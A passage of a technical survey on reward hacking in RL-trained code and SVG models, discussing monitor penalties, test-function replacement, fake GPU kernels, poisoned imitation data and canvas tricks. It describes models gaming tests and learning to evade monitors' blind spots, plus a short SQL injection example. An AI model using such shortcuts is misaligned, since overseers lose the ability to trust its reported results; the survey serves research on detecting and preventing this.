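However, the model had been told in its prompt that printing the expected outputs of the example inputs counted as success. Under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of attempts took a shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can suppress cheating that the prompt encouraged, but not how well the same penalty would work on an agent that finds its own shortcuts in a large repository.

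Sometimes a team can remove the shortcut. In an early run of *Maco-RL* (2026), a project that trains agents on a mixture of tasks, agents recovered exposed reference solutions in 12.3% of their attempts on one set of coding tasks. Those attempts made up 42.8% of all rewarded attempts. The team removed the leaks it had found and protected the test files. Removing a leak avoids the need for a detector that agents could fool, but it works only for leaks that someone has noticed. The Qwen team had cleaned its environments before training and still needed the monitor.

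### How large a penalty has to be

A little arithmetic explains why some penalties work and others fail. Let a pass be worth 1, and let q be the chance that an honest attempt passes. Suppose a shortcut always passes. The monitor flags a share d of shortcuts and, by mistake, a share f of honest attempts, and each flag costs P. A shortcut then earns 1 − dP on average and an honest attempt earns q − fP. Honest work pays better if

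$$P\,(d - f) > 1 - q$$

If the model solves 30% of its problems and the monitor is perfect, the penalty must exceed 0.7. If the monitor is right 90% of the time about both honest attempts and shortcuts, the penalty must exceed 0.875. If the monitor is no better than chance, d equals f and no penalty is large enough. The required penalty shrinks as the model solves more problems honestly.

The results of Jiang and colleagues roughly follow this rule. Their model ended up passing honestly in about 30% of attempts. With their probe, a penalty weight of 0.5 had almost no effect, and 81% of passing solutions still used shortcuts. A weight of 1 reduced that share to 30% after 120 training steps and to zero in longer runs. A weight of 2 reduced it to 2–3% within 120 steps. Slow progress at a weight of 1 makes sense because a detected shortcut then earns 0, the same as an honest failure.

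The rule assumes that d stays the same during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this assumption in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* and found that it did not hold. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Code that passed the tests earned 3.0 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. They deliberately included a flaw that let a submission replace the function that runs the tests, but neither the prompt nor any earlier fine-tuning encouraged the model to use it.

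The researchers ran each setup ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They counted a run as hacked if shortcuts outnumbered correct answers, or if the model almost stopped giving correct answers. Without a monitor, every run was hacked. They then penalized attempts flagged by a monitor, which was either a judge model or a probe, but most runs were still hacked. With the standard judge, the trained models solved 12.7% of the test problems, barely more than the roughly 12% they solved before training.

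A simulated monitor suppressed hacking as well as the real monitors did, or better, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. It was given the correct label for whether each attempt was a shortcut, and it reversed that label at random 10% of the time. With a penalty equal to the reward for passing, the rule above implies that honest attempts earn more than shortcuts once the model solves more than 20% of its problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the training problems at the start and about 35% by the time hacking usually began. At that point, an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average and a shortcut 0.8.

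A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so the model can learn to exploit them, whereas random errors give it nothing to learn. In the runs with the standard judge, the model drifted toward shortcuts that the judge missed, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same attempts, the accuracy of three other judge models not used in training fell by 30–34%. A second judge might therefore share the monitor's blind spots, which also matters for the Qwen result.

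The same team had published more hopeful results from a first round of experiments in December 2025, with three runs per setting. A penalty based on the true labels removed the hacking, and the models became slightly better at coding than models trained without the flaw. A probe penalty also brought the hacking rate to zero. A penalty from a judge model gave some protection, but the judge flagged many legitimate solutions and the models learned noticeably less. When the team dropped flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, the model hacked in two of the three runs that used the judge.

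The number of runs explains part of the change between the rounds, but the difference between the probes probably explains more. The first probe was trained on examples of this shortcut, while the standard probe in the later round was trained on other data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the outputs of three hacked runs, it suppressed the hacking again. Such a probe is practical only for someone who already knows what the model will do.

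Adjusting the penalty helped only to a limited extent. Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking at all. When the penalty was twice the reward for passing and grew with the monitor's score, 40% of the runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers, because avoiding the monitor had become the main way to earn reward.

Two other changes helped more. Using a stronger judge model raised the share of test problems solved after training from 12.7% to 19.4%, although the two judges had looked about equally accurate beforehand. Mixing in easier problems, so that the model solved 49% at the start instead of 20%, cut the share of hacked runs from 100% to 60% even without a monitor. The rule predicts the direction of this effect, since a higher q makes honest work more rewarding. No intervention eliminated the hacking without reducing performance.

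### GPU code that calls the function it should replace

Better tests would have caught some of the cheating in the cases so far, but they would not catch a shortcut common in GPU programming. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one calculation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices, and a fast one can save a lot of computing time. Libraries such as PyTorch already contain good kernels, so the point of training a model to write them is to get faster ones.

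In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels in Triton, a language designed for writing them. The test runs the model's code and a PyTorch reference on five random inputs and compares the outputs. A model can pass by writing a kernel that does nothing useful and having PyTorch do the real calculation. The output is correct for every possible input, so further tests of the output would not reveal the shortcut, even though the code is worthless to anyone who wanted a new kernel.

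TritonRL adds checks on the code. A rule-based program confirms that the code contains a Triton kernel and calls it, and flags code that relies on PyTorch for the main work. A judge model, Qwen3-235B, then decides whether the kernel really performs the task. Code can receive the correctness and speed rewards only if it passes these checks.

KernelBench, the benchmark in this experiment, has one level of tasks with single operations and another with combined operations. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of ten attempts, judged first by the output test alone and then with the extra checks added.

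| Model | Single operations, test only | With checks | Combined operations, test only | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before any training | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| AutoTriton, an earlier kernel model | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL after imitation only | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| TritonRL after reinforcement learning | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |

AutoTriton scores highest in the table at both levels when only the output test is applied. Its score on combined operations falls from 94 to 1 when the checks are added. Its developers had also used reinforcement learning, but with weaker checks on the code, and Woo and colleagues found that it produced fake kernels more often than the model it started from. The two systems also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate.

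The gate seems to have worked for single operations. Almost all of the trained model's successes pass the checks, though the evaluation again uses the same checks as the training. The results for combined operations are weaker. The gap between the two scores was 54 points both before and after reinforcement learning, so the model produced more real kernels but just as many fake ones.

This may be because it had trained only on single operations. But when the team trained on combined operations instead, the model solved only 16% of tasks with genuine kernels, compared with 23% after training on the easier single operations. Genuine successes were so rare that the gate left the model little to learn from. A variant that first imitated a different model and then trained on more varied inputs did better. It passed the output test on 37% of tasks and solved 28% with genuine kernels.

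Rewarding speed raised a further problem, because a good plan can end in faulty code. The team therefore rewarded the planning part of each answer for speed and the code for correctness. This version solved 78% of the single-operation tasks, while versions that applied one mixture of the two rewards to the whole answer solved 65–75%.

### Which second signal finds the problem

One commonly suggested signal to add is a set of tests hidden from the agent, because code that merely fits the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues compared this method with model judges and with a check for edits to the test files. They hid 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten tests, and reviewed the suspicious cases by hand.

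The hidden tests did little to identify shortcuts. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Seven of these were reward hacks, three used a rule of thumb that happened to fit the visible cases, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or mishandled an unusual input. The tests also covered too few situations, so three of Claude Code's solutions passed all of them using a rule of thumb that was wrong in general. Some agents hardcoded answers to a few tests but failed others, so a filter that checks only passing code would have missed these solutions.

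Judge models did better on the problems with sound tests. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with every human label for Codex and Claude Code, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But only 12 of the 308 solutions were confirmed hacks, and reviewers checked few of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would probably have gone unnoticed. Contest solutions are also short, and other researchers cited in the paper found judges much less reliable on SWE-Bench, where the code is longer and the goals more complicated.

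None of these agents had trained against the judges. In the LeetCode experiment, judges with similar accuracy before training performed quite differently during it, so high accuracy on a fixed set of solutions is weak evidence that a judge will work well in training. Comments and explanations in the code at least cannot change the result of a hidden test, and hidden tests take little compute to run.

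The choice also depends on the shortcut. Hidden tests can expose code that fits only the visible tests, and comparing files reveals any that were altered. Neither helps if the agent downloaded the original fix, since that fix is correct and will pass any fair test. Only the log of the agent's actions can reveal the download. For a kernel that calls PyTorch, reading the code is enough. A project that adds hidden tests because they are easy to add may therefore miss the shortcut that earns the most reward, as the Qwen team would have if it had done the same.

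### How little bad data is enough

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already tries occasionally, so it matters how often the model cheats before this training begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and the test is in another. It can edit both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the puzzle or disable the test. The reward depends on the test, but the researchers separately check whether the model solved the original puzzle.

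Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports similar difficulty in getting models to cheat. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable flaw, and its Qwen 3 models learned to exploit them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. Yet a smaller Qwen 3 model hacked in every unmonitored run of the LeetCode experiment. One likely reason is that every LeetCode problem had the same flaw, so a model that discovered it once could exploit it in all of them, whereas a model facing 26 kinds of flaw has to discover many.

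Khalifa and colleagues then added a common preparatory step, in which the model first imitates a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This filtering is normal, but o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, and those solutions also passed. The cheating solutions made up about 1.2% of the set, or fewer than 200 examples.

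After imitation training, the models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, several previously immune models began to cheat within 100 steps. By the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were cheating in more than 96% of cases and solving fewer puzzles honestly. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same data, but its cheating rate stayed near zero, so the effect depends on the model. EleutherAI also found a difference between model families. After fine-tuning on examples of some exploits, GPT-OSS models used new kinds of exploit in about 25% of cases without being prompted to, while Qwen models did so in fewer than 5%.

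Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating solutions between 5% and 20% in sets of exactly 2,000 examples. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45–52% with the larger ones. Cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that a judge model classified as cheating rose from 3% to 38% after both stages of training.

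The team tried several remedies on that model. Instructions not to touch the tests stopped most of the cheating, but the stricter wording also reduced the share of puzzles solved to zero. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for a detected cheat kept the cheating rate below 20% while the model continued to improve at the puzzle, and the larger penalties worked better. Even with the largest penalty, cheating received a higher reward than an honest failure. This remaining incentive was tolerable here because the detector was exact and the model could learn to solve most of the puzzles.

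The most effective remedy was to remove the cheating solutions before the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning with the same flawed reward and no penalty then produced almost no cheating, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy. Removing these solutions requires a reliable check for correctness, but the check is used only once, on a fixed set of examples, so no model in training can learn to get around it.

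## Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would not merge

A software project can reject a change that passes fair tests without any of the shortcuts described above. In open-source projects, maintainers make this decision. They are developers who review proposed changes and merge the good ones into the shared code. They have to read, fix and extend that code for years, so they care about more than whether it works.

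### What a maintainer checks

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around whether maintainers would merge a change. It was written at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also set the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it, which cover six questions.

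| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Adds its own tests and runs them; a language model may first adapt them to the names the agent chose |
| Does it break anything else? | Runs commands in the project and looks for errors |
| Does it meet the project's build and style rules? | Runs the project's own tools |
| Do the agent's new tests catch the original problem? | Runs them on the unrepaired code, where they must fail |
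| Does it touch only what it needs to? | Compares the changed files and lines with set limits, sometimes with a judge model's help |
| Is it readable, well designed and in keeping with the project? | Asks a judge model to compare the change with a written criterion |

A program can answer most of these questions, and only the last depends entirely on a judge model. But the usual training reward covers only the first two, and only to the extent that the tests check them.

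One of the tasks, from a C++ project, shows how code can behave correctly and still fail review. The agent has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING`, which prints a warning to the error stream, and use it everywhere the project prints warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr     << "second line\n";
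```

The criteria require a single call:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text today, so a test of the current output cannot distinguish them. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, Claude's version will put the first line in the file and the second on the screen.

### How much passing code fails review

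METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared test results with human review twice. In the first, a small study reported in *Research Update* (2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large projects. The issues had taken the human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent did not see the tests, and METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online. The agent passed the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and found none that was ready to merge.

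Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the study is weak evidence of how often working code fails review, but it is more useful for showing why. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, two had other quality problems, and in one the main function was still wrong or incomplete. All but the last of these problems were about as common among the 11 changes that had failed the tests. METR estimated that a passing change needed another 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

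The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is much stronger evidence because real maintainers reviewed the code. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the changes, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They were not told which changes were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of those.

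METR divides each model's merge rate by that figure to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. A change that fails the tests counts as rejected. On average, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers would have merged its changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes.

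The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one. They rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of their rejections of human changes were over small problems.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes failed to fix the issue, some broke other code, and others were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Some of the rejected changes therefore had ordinary bugs that the tests missed. The share of each reason also differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected most of the additional passing changes for poor quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

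Some features of the study favour the agents and others put them at a disadvantage. The maintainers ignored missing tests, a fault in all four of the passing changes from 2025. But each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR also assumes that a change that fails the tests would fail review. It checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. However, OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise* that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to validate one particular change. If valid changes fail more often than METR found, the true gap is smaller.

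The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR found some sign that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only the models that were the best at their release.

### Newer models on FrontierCode 2.0

The models in METR's study are at least a year old. The best evidence on current models is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version of the benchmark that appeared in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt leaves out but a careful developer would infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one place and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

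The benchmark scores a change zero if it fails any blocking criterion, such as correctness or a limit on scope. Otherwise, the score is the weighted share of all the criteria the change meets. Some composite rewards have the same form, a gate followed by a weighted sum.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
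| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gave that model 49.1% on version 2.0.

These scores are not merge rates. A change that clears every blocker can earn at most 1, so at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts must have cleared them all, and probably rather more. The scores also don't measure how much working code fails review, because a change with a bug and one with an unacceptable design both get zero. METR's older figures are still the better source for that.

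Cognition's work on the reference solutions also suggests that being merged by a maintainer is a fairly loose standard. In 80% of the tasks, the reference differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged changes. This fits METR's result that maintainers rejected a third of the human changes.

### Whether a second score tracks what users prefer

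Most people who use coding models do not maintain large projects, and their priorities may differ from those of maintainers. In *SWE-IF* (2025), first titled *Vibe Checker*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues studied what predicts these users' preferences. They wrote 30 instructions about style, program logic, documentation, error handling and libraries, each with a program that checks whether the code complies. One instruction limits line length, for example, and another limits the number of branches in a function. Most of the checks come from linters, tools that read code without running it and flag bad style and likely mistakes.

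For 31 models, the team measured F, the share of programming problems solved, and I, the share of cases in which the model followed one added instruction. It compared both with ratings from LMArena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models. The site's coding section has collected more than 800,000 votes. The composite score was

$$\alpha I + (1-\alpha) F$$

with α between 0 and 1. On everyday programming tasks, this score correlated best with the ratings at α = 0.4. When the team correlated the models' rank order instead of the ratings themselves, the best value was 0.7. Instruction following alone also predicted the rank order better than test results alone, by more than 0.1. On contest problems it was the other way round, which makes sense because a contest entry only has to be right.

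The team chose the α with the highest correlation on the same 31 models, and the options included α = 0 and α = 1, so the best mixture could not do worse than either score alone. The mixture won by a clear margin, but choosing α on some models and measuring the correlation on others would be a fairer test. The correlation is also between models, and a model that follows style instructions well is probably better in other ways that voters notice, so the result doesn't show that rewarding short lines would please people.

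In the same experiments, adding five instructions to the prompt lowered the solve rate on the everyday tasks by a relative 5.8% on average, and giving the instructions one at a time lowered it by 9.3%. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, correctness and style behaved like substitutes, at least when models were asked to satisfy both.

### What would show that training is the cause

METR's results do not show that training on tests made the models write poor code. The models may have been no better at satisfying maintainers before that training, or they may have known too little about each project's conventions. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. If that is right, training probably did not destroy the models' ability to write good code.

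Reinforcement learning on code need not make the code less mergeable. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model made by further reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, which had already had a lot of such training for coding. The new model scores about six points higher than Kimi K3 on both versions of FrontierCode (see the table above). If the reward consisted of tests alone, this gain is evidence against crowding out, because mergeability improved without being rewarded. If the reward also included checks like FrontierCode's, the gain is evidence for composite rewards instead. Cognition also built FrontierCode, and may have had its criteria in mind when it trained the model.

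Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for both passing tests and code quality. Maintainers would review changes from both copies and from the starting model without knowing which model wrote them. If the tests-only copy did worse than the starting model on issues both had solved, the training would have harmed quality, whereas equal results would mean it had merely neglected quality. The comparison has to be limited to issues both had solved because a trained model also solves harder problems, and its code may be messier there just because the problems are harder.

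### Adding program analysis to the reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, ran most of this experiment, but with a program in place of the maintainers. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward was the average of two scores: the share of unit tests passed, and a quality score, which was 1 if program analysis found no defects and 0 otherwise. Code that did not run got −1.

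Program analysis examines code without running it. For security, the team's detector traces whether text from a user can reach a dangerous operation unchecked. Take two ways of looking up hotel rooms in a database:

```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price < {max_price}")
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price < ?", (max_price,))
```

For an ordinary price, both lines return the same rooms. But if a user enters `0 OR 1=1` as the price, the first line treats it as part of the query and returns every room. This is called SQL injection, and attackers use it to read or alter data without authorization. The second line treats any input as a plain value. Both lines pass unit tests that use only ordinary prices.

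The team trained separate copies on the tests alone, the analysis alone, and both. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the 7B model's code passed, for two sets of held-out tasks. SafeSQL consists of database queries like the ones above, and APPS+ consists of algorithm problems. For APPS+, the analysis is MyPy, a tool that checks whether a program declares its data types and uses them consistently.

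| Reward | SafeSQL: tests | Analysis | Both | APPS+: tests | Analysis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Tests only | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Analysis only | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Tests and analysis | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

On SafeSQL, training on tests alone nearly eliminated secure code. The starting model's 88% security rate may have been inflated, since a broken program with no query in it cannot be attacked, but the share of programs that both worked and were secure also fell, from 58.8% to 3.5%. At the other two model sizes, that share fell from 20.0% to 2.4% and from 27.1% to 5.9%. Because only the reward differed between the copies, this is direct evidence that rewarding tests can cause the loss of a quality that the tests ignore.

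The analysis score hardly moved on APPS+ and fell only from 39% to 35% on SecCodePLT+, a set of tasks with 17 kinds of security weakness. On SecCodePLT+, the share of code that was both working and secure rose from 11% to 29% because so much more of it worked. The analysis score probably changed little because most weaknesses don't help a program pass the tests, whereas pasting values into a query is an easy way to get the right rows.

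Compared with training on tests alone, training on the combined reward lowered the 7B model's test pass rate by about one point on SafeSQL and two on SecCodePLT+, and did not lower it on APPS+. Pass rates fell more for Zhong and colleagues' models when they had to follow style instructions from a prompt, so the conflict between correctness and quality may arise partly because models have not been trained to achieve both.

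In early experiments with the analysis score as the only reward, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no defects. The averaged reward doesn't fully prevent this, since a harmless program that runs but fails every test still earns 0.5, as much as an insecure one that passes them all. In practice, the model went on to learn both security and correctness. In one example tracked through training, the code became secure first and correct later.

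Yao and colleagues also tried replacing the detector with security tests, which attack the program and check the outcome. On SecCodePLT+, 32% of the 7B model's code then both worked and was secure, compared with 62% with the detector. This comparison favours the detector, because the detector is also used to measure security. However, the ordinary test pass rate, which is measured without the detector, was also 12 points lower with the security tests.

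The same problem affects the main results, since the detector that supplied the reward also measured the finished model's security. The team designed it to miss as little as possible and accepted some false alarms, so the model may partly have learned to avoid harmless code that triggers them. On APPS+, "quality" means only that MyPy reports no errors. Much of that gain could come from adding type annotations to functions, which is useful but a small part of what a maintainer looks for. MyPy does not check, for example, whether a change is twice as long as it should be.

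No human reviewers rated this code, so it is not known how much of the gain a maintainer would notice. Finding out would not be very expensive. METR had four maintainers review about 340 changes. A panel of that size could probably detect a difference of 15 percentage points in merge rates if it split its reviews evenly between code from a copy of the model trained on tests alone and code from a copy trained on tests and analysis.

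## Vector graphics code rewarded for resembling a target image

Code that draws a picture suits reinforcement learning better than most code, because a program can compare the result with the picture it should produce. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format for drawings. A photo file stores a grid of coloured pixels, whereas an SVG file lists shapes, so a designer can enlarge it without blur and edit each shape separately. This file draws a red disc on a white square:

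```xml
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect width="100" height="100" fill="white"/>
  <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="red"/>
</svg>
```

The `viewBox` sets the coordinate system, here 100 units wide and 100 high. A program called a renderer turns the text into pixels.

### From a drawing to a score

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, used this comparison as a reward. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models, which can read images, on 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG files, then applied GRPO. For each of about 16,000 images, the model wrote 64 SVG files, a renderer drew them, and a program scored each drawing against the original.

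The pixel term of the reward rescales the pixel values of both images to have mean 0 and variance 1, and then computes

$$R_{\text{pixel}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(a_k - b_k)^2$$

Here a and b are the rescaled values in the target and the drawing, and the lowest possible score is −1. Because of the rescaling, the formula equals 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two images. A perfect copy gets 1 and an unrelated image gets about −1. A washed-out copy, with every colour moved halfway to white, also gets 1, because correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast.

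The edge term compares only the outlines in the two images, after thickening and blurring them so that outlines that almost match still earn some reward. The perceptual term uses DreamSim, which runs both images through three neural networks and compares the features they extract. It is less sensitive to shapes shifted by a few pixels.

The length term favours short files because a program can always improve pixel accuracy by adding more shapes. LIVE, a program that adjusts shapes until they fit an image, reached a lower pixel error (2.2) than any of the trained models on the team's test set, but its files were about 18,000 tokens longer than the originals.

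The reward is a weighted sum of these terms. On the test set, training reduced the 7B model's pixel error from 8.60 to 4.01. It also cut the excess length of the model's files, relative to the originals, from about 2,800 tokens to about 250. On icons from outside the training data, however, the model's pixel error rose from 6.2 to 7.4. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to thin lines on white backgrounds, where a small shift changes many pixels.

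### A canvas of one pixel

At first, the renderer took the size of the image from the `viewBox` in the model's file, and the scoring program shrank the target to match. The model learned to write `viewBox="0 0 1 1"`, which reduced the target to a single pixel that held little more than its average colour. A chessboard and a page that is half black and half white would both become the same grey pixel, so one would receive a perfect score as a copy of the other.

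The team now renders every drawing at the target's own size and proportions, so the model can no longer control the measurement, just as locking the test file prevents a coding agent from changing its tests. Adding another signal would not have helped, because a perceptual score or a judge would have had almost no detail to assess in the same shrunken images. Models trained on layout measurements of slides have found similar tricks.

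### Files that kept shrinking

If L is the length of the model's file and L₀ that of the original, the length term is

$$R_{\text{length}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\; L - L_0/2)}{L_0}\right)^2$$

The length term is 0.75 for a file as long as the original and 1 for a file half as long. If the length and pixel terms have equal weight, this gain of 0.25 offsets a drop of 0.125 in the drawing's correlation with its target.

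In some runs, the files kept getting shorter until the output was unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues blame the length term for encouraging the model to keep shrinking its files below half the original length. But in their formula the term is constant below that point, so it can explain only how the shrinking began. Perhaps the updates had made the model so likely to end files early that it went past that point, and the length term did nothing to reverse this.

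The team tried giving −1 to any file below half the original length, but found it more stable to start the length term's weight at 0.1 and raise it gradually during training. At a weight of 0.1, halving the file's length makes up for a drop in correlation of only 0.0125.

Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, later measured the effect of this weight. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the pixel term plus the same length term, with weights from 0 to 20. A moderate weight shortened the files and improved several measures of quality, while a strong one shortened them further and made the drawings much worse. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, changed the shape of the term instead:

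| File length relative to the original | Rodriguez and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Half or less | 1 | 1 |
| The same | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 0 | 1 |
| Twice | −1 | 0.75 |
| Three times | −1 | 0 |

The newer term penalises bloated files but does not reward shortening a file of reasonable length. The 7B model trained with it still wrote compact files, averaging 634 tokens compared with about 8,900 after fine-tuning alone, and its pixel error fell too. The model was also trained to look at its first drawing and correct it, so the term does not account for all of the improvement.

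### Writing the words instead of drawing them

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a model to draw from a written description. This task has no target image, so the reward used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. SVG files can contain text, and the model learned to write the prompt on the canvas. An image of the words "purple clipboard" gets a high CLIP score for that prompt even though it shows no clipboard.

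The team responded by deleting text elements before rendering and adding a judge model to the reward. The judge answered yes-or-no questions about the drawing, such as whether it resembled the description. Since the team describes both changes together, it is hard to know how much the judge contributed. Deleting text also rules out legitimate uses, such as the word on a stop sign, and would miss letters drawn as ordinary shapes.

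A judge does not reliably prevent this hack. *RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a judge model that scored each drawing on a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. One experiment used a stricter rubric and explicitly penalized readable text that hinted at the prompt, but the model increasingly wrote the prompt's words into its drawings anyway. Its quality score on illustrations was 0.536, compared with 0.693 under the standard rubric.

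The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. It had a weight of 2, whereas each item in the standard rubric has a weight of 4 or 5. If the stricter rubric used similar weights, a label that raised two items' scores by 0.3 each would have added more to the total than the penalty subtracted. The standard rubric has no separate penalty, but it requires the picture itself to convey the idea.

The three repairs in the 2025 project differed. For the tiny `viewBox`, the team corrected a measurement. For the shrinking files, it reduced the weight of a signal that it had added to improve the reward, because that signal had caused the failure. It added a judge only for the written prompts, along with a rule that removed text. Combining signals therefore caused one of the three problems and, at most, helped solve another.

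### How much the extra terms added

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained copies of the 3B model on different parts of the reward. The table gives the pixel error (lower is better) and the DINO score (higher is better), which compares image features from the DINOv2 network.

| Reward | Pixel error | DINO score |
|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 7.48 | 92.60 |
| Pixel | 4.77 | 95.85 |
| Edge | 4.60 | 95.60 |
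| Pixel and edge | 4.50 | 95.65 |
| Perceptual | 4.90 | 95.90 |
| Perceptual, on outlines only | 4.85 | 96.00 |
| All terms | 4.55 | 96.00 |

The pixel term alone achieved about 92% of the full reward's reduction in pixel error. Adding the other terms lowered the error by a further 0.22 and raised the DINO score by 0.15. The pixel and edge terms alone gave a slightly lower pixel error than the full reward. The team concludes that the full combination works best overall, but the differences are small. Each figure is also the best its run reached during training, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

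The starting figure is also uncertain. The paper's main results list 9.48 for what appears to be the same model, with identical scores on the other three measures, so one of the two numbers is probably a typo. If 9.48 is right, the pixel term's share is about 96%.

The gain is probably small because all the image terms measure resemblance to the same target, so a drawing that improves on one usually improves on the others. Even a model trained only on the perceptual term, which never compares individual pixels, reached a pixel error of 4.90. In Yao and colleagues' experiment with database queries, by contrast, the tests and the security analysis measured different things, and adding the analysis changed the result completely.

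The tests also resemble the rewards. Pixel error is close to what the pixel term measures, and DINOv2 is one of the three networks inside DreamSim. The finished model draws five candidates, and a program keeps the one with the lowest pixel error. This is legitimate because the user has the target image, but it gives the model an advantage on that measure. The table also leaves out file length, which the length term was meant to improve. The results include no human ratings, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference between 4.77 and 4.55.

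Kaduri and colleagues got a much larger improvement without adding a different kind of signal. A renderer can draw an unfinished SVG file, so they scored the picture after each drawing command. They rewarded each command's tokens according to the resulting change in the pixel score, and the whole file according to the final picture. With this method, unlike ordinary GRPO, a useful curve can get more reward than a stray blot in the same file.

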